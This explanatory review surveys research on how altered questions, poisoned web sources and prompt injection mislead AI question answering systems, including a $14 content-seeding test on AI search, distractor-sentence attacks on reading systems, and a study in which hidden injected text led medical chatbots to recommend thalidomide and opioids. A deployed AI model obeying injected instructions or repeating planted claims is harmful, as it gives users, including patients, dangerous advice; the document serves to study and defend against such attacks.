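# How manipulated inputs make deployed question answering systems give wrong or dangerous answers

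## How a question answering system produces an answer and where its inputs can be altered

A question answering system is software that directly answers questions asked in ordinary language. It replies in prose, often with a few links, whereas older search engines returned a list of pages. Examples include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the AI summaries above ordinary search results, medical chatbots, and the assistants that companies connect to their own manuals and policies. Almost all now run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues.

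OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). In October 2026, Alphabet said its Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

A question answering system's answers depend on text that the company running it did not write. Users write the questions, and strangers write most of the web pages and documents that supply the facts. Someone who wants the system to give a particular answer can try to change the question or the sources, and often needs only an account on a public website.

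### One question, step by step

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has hurt his back and wants to know whether he can also take ibuprofen. The standard advice is not to, unless his doctor agrees, because taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding. He types the question into an AI search service, a chatbot or search engine that answers from live web pages.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI search usually answers a question. Software rewrites the question into search queries, a web search fetches candidate pages, a program called a reranker scores them for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes a cited answer from the passages that remain. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An assistant that searches a hospital's internal documents works in much the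 same way, but on a smaller and more private collection. A deep-research agent runs many web searches for one question, then writes a long report with citations.

The man's question goes into the context, which is all the text the language model receives when it answers. The context also includes the operator's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and, later, the retrieved passages. He controls his own wording, but he can introduce an error by accident. If he asks how many ibuprofen tablets are safe with warfarin "since my pharmacist said it was fine", and the pharmacist never said that, he has asked a false-premise question, one that takes something untrue for granted. Other people can also affect the wording, for instance when he pastes in a paragraph from a website or uses a prompt that somebody posted online. An altered question here means one whose wording or content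 the user or someone else has changed in a way that changes the answer when it should not. Rewriting the question after he has sent it is much harder, because it requires access to his device, his account or the company's servers. Tampering with the operator's instructions also requires such access.

The search step is far more open because it draws on the public web. An altered source is a document or page that someone has written or edited to make a system that processes it give a false or chosen answer. Liu and colleagues asked what a person could do if they could only register accounts and post. They looked at 22 publishing platforms connected with sites that AI search often cites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting, and 18 published new posts within minutes or with no visible review. Much of this material is user-generated content, which is text that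 members of the public can add to a site, such as forum comments and wiki edits. The AI company decides which sites to cite and a different company decides who may write on them, but neither is accountable for the combined result.

A private document collection is less exposed because outsiders cannot post to it directly. However, an employee with editing rights can change a file, and these collections also include outside material, such as a supplier's manual or a letter from another clinic. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for placing false or manipulative text in a collection that a system retrieves or learns from.

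A fetched page does not always reach the answer, because the reranker passes on only some of the candidates. An outsider without access to the operator's systems cannot change its scores directly, but can write content designed to score well. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the business of writing or placing web content so that AI search will retrieve, cite or repeat it, and much of it is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues bought a sample of this service for $14. The vendor put 13 posts about an invented research topic on five public platforms within 28 minutes, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them. This was a single purchase, but in the team's own tests, 8 of 10 services cited the team's posts about a made-up concept within seven days.

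These results may not apply to questions about warfarin. A made-up concept is an extreme data void, a subject with so little reliable text that whoever publishes first supplies most of what a search finds. Decades of leaflets and hospital pages already cover drug interactions, and a new forum post would have to displace them. The place of publication also mattered. Articles on a self-hosted WordPress site remained uncited after a week, even when there were 40 of them. Liu and colleagues state that they do not claim reliable control over arbitrary answers.

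The model then writes the answer. Changing passages after retrieval but before the model receives them requires access inside the system, such as through a compromised cache. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places changes to the model itself earlier, before deployment. Somebody can corrupt the training data, or edit the parameters of a freely downloadable model and pass it on. Outsiders can alter some training data because developers collect so much of it from the web. The paper cites an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Whether the passages or the model were changed matters for repair, because deleting a false web page can help a system that looks the page up afresh but not a model that has already learned from it.

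Finally, the user sees a few sentences with links. An attacker would need access to the service or the user's device to change what appears on the screen, but the owner of a linked page can rewrite that page at any time. The links are also an imperfect record of where the answer came from. Retrieval, citation and use are separate stages, so a system can retrieve a page without citing it, or cite a page that contributed little to the wording. Checking every link is also tedious. Liu and colleagues measured averages ranging from about 6.5 citations per question on Qwen to 52 on Grok.

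### Text to believe, text to report and text to obey

The passages retrieved for the warfarin question might include a hospital leaflet warning against the combination, a forum comment calling the warning a myth, and a web page with a line that tells AI systems to recommend a certain herbal painkiller. A competent human assistant would give these texts different standing, relying on the leaflet, perhaps mentioning that some people online dispute it, and ignoring the instruction to recommend the painkiller.

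A language model does not keep its instructions separate from the data it processes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this problem to an older one in databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and badly written sites would run them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine could never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, in the same way whoever wrote that text. David C gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the tool to approve him for interview, and the tool may comply.

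Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although its operator and user did not intend it to. Goh and colleagues call it direct when it comes in the user's own message and indirect when it comes from a website or document that the system processes. Indirect injection matters more here because the victim is the person asking the question, who may never see the injected text.

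Developers try to mark the difference between instructions and data by labelling each piece of context with its role. The label on text from a web page means, roughly, that the model may use the text to inform its answer but should not follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, and tend to rely on this over the label when the two conflict. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats labels and delimiters as useful but not as a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space, unless its architecture enforces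 a separation. The proof does not establish how often an injection will work on a given product, which only testing can show.

The missing boundary between pasted text and the user's own words causes errors even when nobody is attacking. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text, asks for corrections, and then types a casual remark on the line below. All 20 models sometimes worked the remark into the corrected text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. After a user remarked "I barely slept last night", one model edited a technical question to say that it was written after a sleepless night. Explicit markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models, but a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce it in any of them.

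A false statement in a retrieved passage can be enough to cause a wrong answer, even if the passage contains no instructions, because many systems are told to answer only from the retrieved passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested how strictly a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, followed that instruction. With no passages, and with permission to use what it had learned in training, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages and the instruction to use only those, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. In that set-up, the retrieved text completely replaced the model's own knowledge. Operators want this when the passages are sound, but it leaves the model with no other knowledge to use when they are false.

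### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

Suppose a system wrongly tells a user that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Somebody may have planted that claim, the system may have fetched a page about a different blood thinner, or the model may have generated a fluent falsehood without any manipulation, as language models do. The answer would look the same in each case. A manipulated answer is one that comes out differently because somebody altered the input text. The only way to establish this is to run a control, which means asking the same system the same question without the alteration.

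Fasolino's paper shows how easily an experimental control can go wrong. Fasolino gave the model three retrieved passages per question and corrupted some of them, for instance by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid. In the first published version, the formula for the number of passages to corrupt could never return zero. The control row, which should have had no corrupted passages, therefore had one, and some of its answers placed the tower in Madrid. Fasolino withdrew several claims and ran the experiment again.

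With clean passages, the model in the new version answered correctly 77.6% of the time. Counting every wrong answer under attack would therefore blame the attacker for mistakes the model makes anyway. Fasolino instead took only the cases the model got right with clean passages and measured the share it then got wrong. This "fooled rate" was 0.4% with no passage changed, 35.7% with one changed, and 72.0% with all three corrupted. The design is sound, but the numbers are rough because they come from one small model and 37 distinct questions. The margin of error on the last figure runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

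Security papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system gives the answer the manipulator wanted. This rate means little unless the reader also knows how often the system gives that answer without manipulation. That baseline is close to zero and takes little effort to measure when the answer is an invented name that exists nowhere else, but it may be high when the answer is a common medical misconception.

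### Exposure, adoption and action

The altered text harms the man with the bad back only if three things happen. It must reach the model's context, which is called exposure. The system must then adopt it, by repeating the false claim or following the planted instruction. Finally, the man must act on the answer by taking the tablets. If any of these steps fails, the manipulation doesn't harm him. For example, the search may not return the page, the model may base its answer on the hospital leaflet instead, or the man may call his pharmacist first.

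Hardly any experiment covers exposure, adoption and what readers then do. Fasolino put the corrupted passages directly in front of the model, which guaranteed exposure, and measured adoption and related failures. Liu and colleagues published posts on the open web and checked whether live services cited them and repeated their marker phrases. This measures exposure and mention, which some researchers multiply into a single success rate, but not what a reader would have done. In their strongest case, the markers appeared in 65.7% of later answers. That result and Fasolino's 72.0% don't show that the two methods are about equally dangerous, because Fasolino's figure applies when the attacker already controls every passage the model receives, while Liu's is the best of several attempts to reach the model from outside, on subjects with little competition.

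The same trials can yield very different percentages, depending on what is counted. When all three passages were corrupted, Fasolino's model lost 72.0% of the answers it had previously got right, but only 15.2% of its answers contained the planted falsehood. Much of the gap comes from refusals, which count as lost answers. The categories also overlap. Across the whole experiment, in 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value, the model added that the information was insufficient. A refusal would probably send the man with the warfarin to a pharmacist, but a confident yes might not, and it is hard to guess how he would interpret a yes that is then withdrawn.

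## The added sentence that misled reading comprehension systems

By 2017, systems that answered questions about a paragraph they were given scored nearly as well as human readers. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph without changing the question or the correct answer. The average score of sixteen published systems fell by more than half.

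These systems predate today's chatbots, and the experiment involved no live product. Jia and Liang gave each system the added sentence directly, so they measured how often it misled the systems, not how often a system would encounter such a sentence in use. Researchers still use their basic method of adding text that should not affect the answer and counting how many answers change.

### How the sentence was built

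The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a run of words in the paragraph, so a system only has to pick it out. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer and recall R is the share of the correct answer's words that the system returned. If the correct answer is "Denver Broncos" and the system returns "Broncos", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, which researchers usually write as 67. The best system at the time scored 84.7 and human readers scored 91.2.

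According to one SQuAD paragraph, Peyton Manning played in a Super Bowl at 39, breaking the record of John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system named BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

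A program wrote the first draft of each added sentence. It first altered the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution. The program then picked a false answer of roughly the right grammatical type, "Central Park", from a fixed list. It used about 50 rules to combine the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five paid online workers each corrected the grammar, and three others removed any version that was still ungrammatical or that contradicted the true answer.

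Changing the question keeps the test fair. The Jeff Dean sentence is about a different number and a different game, so John Elway is still the only correct answer. Jia and Liang checked 100 of BiDAF's failures by hand and found only one where a reader could take the added sentence as an answer to the question.

### What happened to the scores

The main version of the attack, AddSent, tried every approved sentence on the system, up to five per question, and kept the one that lowered its score most. Average F1 over the sixteen systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the most resistant system scored 46.6. Because choosing the most damaging sentence exaggerates the effect of a single sentence, Jia and Liang also tested one approved sentence picked at random, and the systems scored between 30.4 and 56.0.

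Another version, AddAny, did not require the added text to make sense. It started with ten random common words and repeatedly replaced them, sometimes with words from the question, to lower the system's expected score. Average F1 across four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. The attack can take thousands of queries per question, and the attacker must see the probabilities that the system assigns to possible answers.

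The gibberish also transferred poorly between systems. Strings tuned against a system called Match-LSTM left BiDAF with an F1 between 50 and 61. The readable sentences transferred much better. Those chosen against Match-LSTM cut BiDAF's F1 to about 40, close to the 34 it scored on sentences chosen against BiDAF itself.

Human readers still answered mostly correctly. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but that score takes the worst result from up to five groups of readers, and any group makes some mistakes even without being misled. With only one added sentence, chosen at random, their F1 fell to 89.2. When people changed from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for the four main systems.

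### Matching words and missing the relation

Jia and Liang called the weakness overstability. The reading systems treated a sentence as an answer to the question even though a crucial word was different. They seemed to select the passage that shared the most words with the question and to give too little weight to who did what. An image classifier can make the opposite mistake, changing its answer after a change to the picture that no person would notice.

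The pattern of errors supports this. Of the questions BiDAF still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared a sequence of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those the attack made it get wrong. The attack also failed more often on short questions, probably because changing one word in a short question leaves little in common between the question and the added sentence.

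Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TASA*, tested the explanation more directly on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Deleting the ordinary content words, such as nouns and verbs, that the answer sentence shared with the question lowered F1 by 16.7 points. Keeping only those shared words and the answer made the sentence unreadable but lowered F1 by just 1.8. Scrambling the remaining words raised F1 by 2.9 in the best of the orderings they tried. The test may somewhat overstate how much BERT relies on shared words, because stripping a sentence down also removes wrong answers that the model might have picked.

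The Twin Answer Sentences Attack (TASA) exploits this reliance on matching keywords with two changes to the text. It rewrites the true sentence with synonyms, so that "Tesla investigated" becomes "Tesla looked into" and no longer matches the question's wording. It then adds a sentence that keeps the question's keywords but changes the person and the answer, such as one about what "Charlie investigated". The two changes together lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD from 88.2 to 50.9, while either change alone left it near 70. The attack did less damage on collections with longer texts, where one extra sentence is a smaller part of the input.

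Some of TASA's apparent successes are probably not model errors. Cao and colleagues had people check a sample, and the checkers judged that the original answer still held in only 79.1% of cases. In the rest, the rewriting may have changed or obscured the correct answer.

### Training on distracting sentences

Jia and Liang tried to fix the problem by retraining BiDAF on such sentences, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used different false answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained system scored 39.2 on this version, barely better than the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a short list of names.

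Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed these shortcuts by putting the distracting sentence at a random place in each training paragraph and drawing false answers from the whole dataset. Their system then scored between 76 and 77.5 on AddSent and three variants of it, and lost only about one point on ordinary SQuAD questions. Most of the gain came from randomizing the sentence's position. But the distracting sentences in all the variants were made in much the same way, so these scores are little evidence of how the system would handle other kinds of distracting text. Cao and colleagues offer some evidence of wider transfer, since training on TASA examples also helped BERT against AddSent.

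More recently, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, retrained a model called ELECTRA on data that included AddSent examples, which raised its share of exactly correct answers on AddSent from 68.9% to 88.4%. This result is weaker than it looks, because the model may have seen some of the test paragraphs in training. AddSent comes from SQuAD's development set, which they also used to measure ordinary accuracy, so this overlap could also explain why the model's ordinary score rose from 85.5% to 90.0%.

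### How much of the weakness remains

Later models resisted the 2017 sentences better without any special training. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) reported that the best system from 2017 scored 39 under AddSent, while BERT scored 64 and XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69. Bowman complained that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang as proof that current systems fail, although the systems they tested were long out of date. The complaint is fair, and the 2017 figures should not be applied to today's chatbots. But XLNet still scored 20 points lower with the added sentence than without it, and newer tests use harder distractions. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs to questions that require several facts.

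Some newer experiments measure something other than misreading. Jia and Liang left the true answer in the paragraph, so a system that answered "Jeff Dean" had misread it. In the tampering experiment described earlier, Fasolino used a program to change the facts in retrieved passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation, so that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President". A model that repeats a planted value may have read the passage correctly.

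The small Llama model repeated swapped names and changed numbers in 15.2% of trials each, but it repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%, though the automatic check may have missed some. Fasolino could not establish which kind of edit did the most damage, because the program often found nothing to change. When it was supposed to change a number in all three passages, it did so in 6% of cases.

The model's refusals when Fasolino gave it irrelevant passages suggest that distracting text could also be used to stop a system from answering. The model also refused some questions when an ordinary search missed the relevant fact. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when it had to rely on the search results. An attacker could stop answers on a subject by crowding out the useful passages, and would not have to write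 anything false.

*MisleadQA* (2026) measured misreading and misplaced trust separately. It took questions that each of six models answered correctly with no context, then supplied a misleading text. The models gave the planted answer 75.4% of the time when the text made a false statement about the exact subject of the question. They gave it 29.3% of the time when the text made a true statement about a neighbouring subject, the closest modern equivalent of the Jeff Dean sentence. Without OLMo-2-13B, a weak model, the second figure was about 21%. The test was harder than the 2017 one in one respect, because the models had no correct passage to compare with the misleading one.

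Large models can also fail badly when the distraction resembles the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write such distractors for eleven sets of tasks. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, they lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy from 87.3% to 37.4%, while a randomly chosen document lowered it only to 85.0%. The effect varied widely, and general ability did not predict it. On another set, MultihopRAG, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0%, while the freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0% to 72.4%. Google has since released newer models, so these figures describe Gemini as it was in 2025.

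Meaningless text has much less effect on average accuracy, but it can still change individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of invented words in front of ordinary test questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four tests. Yet on three of the tests, accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, and gains on other questions cancelled the losses. For Mistral-Large-3, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by as much as 53 points. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

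### Why a related passage distracts

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, offer an explanation similar to the old one about keywords. A language model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the text in its context, and passages that resemble the question receive a large share. Suppose a related but useless passage receives r times as much attention as plain filler, and such passages replace a fraction p of the filler. In a long context, attention on the passage with the answer falls to about 1/(1 + p(r − 1)) of its starting value. If r is 50, replacing a tenth of the filler cuts that attention to 17%, and replacing all the rest lowers it only to 2%.

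Measured accuracy also dropped early. Gao and colleagues hid one useful passage in about 128,000 tokens of other text and varied the share of related Wikipedia passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the first tenth of these passages accounted for 58% of the total accuracy loss, compared with 10% if the decline had been even. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern among fifty distracting passages. Accuracy was perfect when none of them closely resembled the target, two-thirds when one did and one-third when two did. These values are rough because each setting had only 15 trials, but they suggest that an attacker needs a few well-matched texts more than a large number of texts.

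Training on distracting documents still helps. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, irrelevant documents cut the model's scores by 30–40%, and training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. But the type of training matters. Lee and colleagues found that training a small model, Qwen3-4B, only on worked examples with distractors lowered its average score under question-like distractors from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding it for picking out the helpful information, as well as for correct answers, raised the score to 33.4.

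### From the benchmark to open search

Only the person running the test edits the paragraphs in a benchmark. A critic can reasonably object that these experiments let the attacker add text to the context, which a real attacker would first have to find a way to do, and that an ordinary user will never see a sentence about Jeff Dean in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

Search engines select distracting text on their own. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary searches over Wikipedia and gave a model the retrieved passages that did not contain the answer, one at a time. They told the model to decline if the answer was missing and measured how likely it was to answer anyway. The higher the search had ranked a useless passage, the more likely the model was to answer from it. Adding a reranker made the top results even more distracting. This may be because whatever makes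 a useless passage look relevant to the search engine also makes it look relevant to the model.

When Amiraz and colleagues put a highly distracting passage next to the correct one, seven models lost between 6 and 11 percentage points of accuracy. The loss was far smaller than in 2017 but persisted in the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. In one example, a model was asked to name the film featuring the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. An artificially written passage described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular but mistaken answer, and the model gave that answer anyway.

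The seven models also tended to be vulnerable to the same passages, just as Jia and Liang's readable sentences had worked across systems. Zhang and colleagues found that meaningless text, by contrast, affected different questions in different models. Someone could therefore test plausible text on a freely available model before using it to mislead a commercial service, but Amiraz and colleagues did not try this and tested only freely available models.

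The reply does not show that a system will find an attacker's page. That depends on the competing pages, as the trials with made-up concepts on public platforms suggested, and on who can add files to a private collection. The same kind of harm can happen without an attacker. An accurate leaflet about a different medicine could rank highly for the warfarin question because it shares most of the question's words.

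## Altered patient questions put to medical chatbots

Jia and Liang changed the paragraph that accompanied the question, not the question itself. The question is often a medical chatbot's only information about the patient, so changing it can alter the advice even if no document is false. The man who takes warfarin might misspell its name or mention a test that he has misremembered. A browser extension might secretly add a line to his message before it leaves his computer. Researchers have tested all three situations, though mostly on models that are now old.

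### Typing errors, spacing and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written but kept the medical facts the same. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Simple text rules added typing errors or extra spaces, or put everything in capitals. A small language model rewrote other copies in an uncertain tone or a colourful, dramatic one. Four models then answered the messages: GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

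Another model read each answer and recorded, among other things, whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home and whether it recommended seeing a clinician. Because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, the researchers also resubmitted the unaltered messages to measure how often the advice changed anyway. Compared with this baseline, advice about managing at home changed 7.0 percentage points more often after typing errors, 6.4 after extra spaces, 9.8 with an uncertain tone and 12.9 with a colourful one. Advice about seeing a clinician was steadier, changing 3.1 points more often after typing errors and 0.9 after extra spaces.

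Some of these changes were improvements, and overall accuracy on these messages stayed about the same. But one dangerous error became more common. The share of patients whom a model newly and wrongly told to manage at home rose by 1.8 percentage points after typing errors, 3.1 after extra spaces and 5.9 after colourful rewriting. An average score doesn't show this, because unnecessary advice to seek care can become rarer at the same time. Gains and losses also cancelled out in Zhang and colleagues' tests with meaningless text.

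The result for colourful messages is the hardest to interpret because they were 10 to 15% longer than the originals, and a doctor might also respond differently to a dramatic message than to a plain one. Extra spaces have no medical meaning, so the 6.4-point increase is clearer evidence of a fault. They also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients, even though Gourabathina and colleagues had removed cases where the patient's sex mattered medically.

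Another test used 1,333 altered cases, most of them from the US medical licensing exam, with AI programs playing the patients in conversations with the models. In conversations of several turns, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 6.5 percentage points with typing errors and 9.1 with extra spaces. The exact figures probably do not apply to a chatbot in 2026, because none of the four models is current, and language models rewrote some of the messages and scored the answers.

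### One invented clinical detail

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested how six language models respond to invented medical details. Their paper appeared in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. Physicians designed 300 short patient cases for the test, each with one false detail (Medical Economics, 2025). Two of the inventions were a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*).

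The models accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. These rates don't measure whether a model recommended the right care, since it could explain an imaginary blood test and still correctly send the patient to hospital.

The team also added a one-line caution to the query. According to the software company Respan, this lowered the average rate from 65.9% to 44.2%, but changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, did not help.

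*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later tested GPT-5. Respan reports a rate of 65% for GPT-5 without the caution, against 53% for the older GPT-4o. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* gives 7.67% for GPT-5 with the caution. Both are companies' summaries of the study, so the exact numbers are less certain than the direction. If they are right, GPT-5 could usually detect that the detail was suspicious but often did not act on this without the caution. Alternatively, the caution might have made it treat everything as suspect, including real but rare tests. Giving the model real, obscure test names along with the caution would distinguish between these explanations.

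How a false statement is presented also makes a large difference. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added a false sentence supporting one of the wrong options. Models that had first answered correctly then got the question wrong in 18.5% of cases when the sentence was the patient's own belief or claim, 65.2% when it was a plain statement of fact, and 69.5% when it seemed to come from a guideline, a discharge note or another official document.

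This fits the results of a larger study of 20 models, in which Omar's group inserted false recommendations into real hospital discharge notes. Eyal Klang, a senior member of the group, said in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* that the way a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. A model may therefore correct a patient who says "I think ibuprofen is fine with warfarin" but not one who pastes in a false hospital instruction permitting the combination.

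Success also depended on what the false sentence said. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to give a drug, succeeded 64.1% of the time, and false numerical thresholds 60.9%. Striking but irrelevant details succeeded only 20.9% of the time. In most failures the model chose the option that the false sentence supported, so the claim itself, and not just the extra text, had misled it.

It is harder to say how much of this is poor judgment. Exam questions normally contain true facts, so a doctor taking an exam might also accept a guideline printed in the question. Scores from doctors on the same altered questions would help settle this. Zhou and colleagues asked a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers to check a sample of the questions. The panel judged the original answer still correct after the alteration in 84.3% of checks, so some of the apparent failures may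 be defensible answers.

### Text the patient never sees

Lee, Jun and colleagues used simulated patients to test messages to which someone else had added text without the patient's knowledge. Their study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, was published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025.

The main experiment tested three small, inexpensive models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each conversation had six turns. The simulated patient's complaint came first, followed by an assessment. In the third turn the patient asked for treatment, and software added the manipulative text to that request. The model made its main recommendation in the fourth turn. The fifth turn was a question about safety, and the sixth was follow-up advice. The researchers scored the main recommendation and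 the follow-up advice.

Three models were each tested on 12 medical scenarios. Each scenario ran three times per model with the added text and three times without it, giving 108 manipulated conversations and 108 controls.

Lee and colleagues used two methods. In seven scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's own case to make an unsuitable treatment sound reasonable. In the five most dangerous scenarios, it supplied invented evidence, such as a false meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) or a made-up guideline extract that named a reputable source. This evidence existed only inside the conversation, unlike the false papers that other people have planted in the public literature.

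The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite failed in every manipulated conversation. Claude 3 Haiku resisted in 6 of its 36, including all three about thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, and three about oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a cough or flu-like illness.

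The paper's counts by level of harm contain an error. Five clinicians on the research team sorted the scenarios into three levels, and the scenario list has five at the highest level and four at the next. With nine conversations per scenario, there should be 45 conversations at the highest level and 36 at the next. The text reverses these totals, reporting success in 33 of 36 conversations at the highest level. The labels on the two results have probably been swapped, since the failed attacks were three thalidomide refusals at the highest level and three opioid refusals at the next.

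| Harm level | Scenarios | Unsafe advice, recounted from the scenario list | Unsafe advice, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Red ginseng for diabetes, high blood pressure or an infection in pregnancy | 27 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | Red ginseng for cancer or blood in the stool; oxycodone for a severe cough, with or without fever | 33 of 36 | 42 of 45 |
| Extremely high | Oxycodone for a headache or toothache; the opioid meperidine with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous; thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy; methotrexate, which can harm a fetus, with ginseng in pregnancy | 42 of 45 | 33 of 36 |

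The correction raises the success rate at the highest level from 91.7% to 93.3%, which makes no practical difference. The number of unsafe recommendations among the controls is also inconsistent, given as four in one passage and one in another. Both are far below 102, so the discrepancy does not affect the main finding.

The headline rate of 94.4% combines bad advice of very different severity. Of the 108 conversations, 45 were about red ginseng, a herbal product, and recommending it to someone with high blood pressure is a much smaller failure than recommending thalidomide to a pregnant woman. The conversations are also highly repetitive, since they are three runs each of 36 combinations of model and scenario. A different dozen scenarios could have given a noticeably different rate.

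The experiment also does not show which method of manipulation works better, because the researchers tested the two methods on different scenarios and used invented evidence where they expected the strongest resistance. By the recount, the text built on the patient's own details succeeded in 60 of 63 conversations and the invented evidence in 42 of 45.

### How long the bad advice lasted

At the sixth turn, the manipulated recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%). Text added once stays in the context and can affect every later answer. The model's own bad advice stays there too, and may make similar advice more likely in the next answer.

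The manipulation explains only part of this figure. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 manipulated conversations still contained the bad advice at the sixth turn, but so did 10 of the 36 controls, in a milder form. The models were somewhat too willing to suggest opioids even when the question had not been altered. Persistence is clearer in the other scenarios, where the controls rarely went wrong and the manipulated advice lasted in 57 of 72 conversations, or 79%.

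Claude 3 Haiku recovered most often, giving unsafe advice in 30 of 36 conversations at the fourth turn but only 14 at the sixth. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 36 to 31. Between those turns the patient asked "is this safe for me?", which may have prompted some of the corrections. The experiment can't confirm this, because every conversation included that question. If the question did help, it was unreliable protection, since most of the bad advice continued after it.

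### The thalidomide test on larger models

The three main models were small and already old, so Lee and colleagues ran a second test in October 2025 on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then among the leading models. They used only the thalidomide scenario. Code in the browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message, and the conversation continued to the fourth turn.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five runs with the added material, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None of the models recommended it in five control runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini referred to the added material in their first reply, while Claude first referred to it in the second or third turn. In the one run where Claude did not recommend thalidomide, it began to use the material and then corrected itself.

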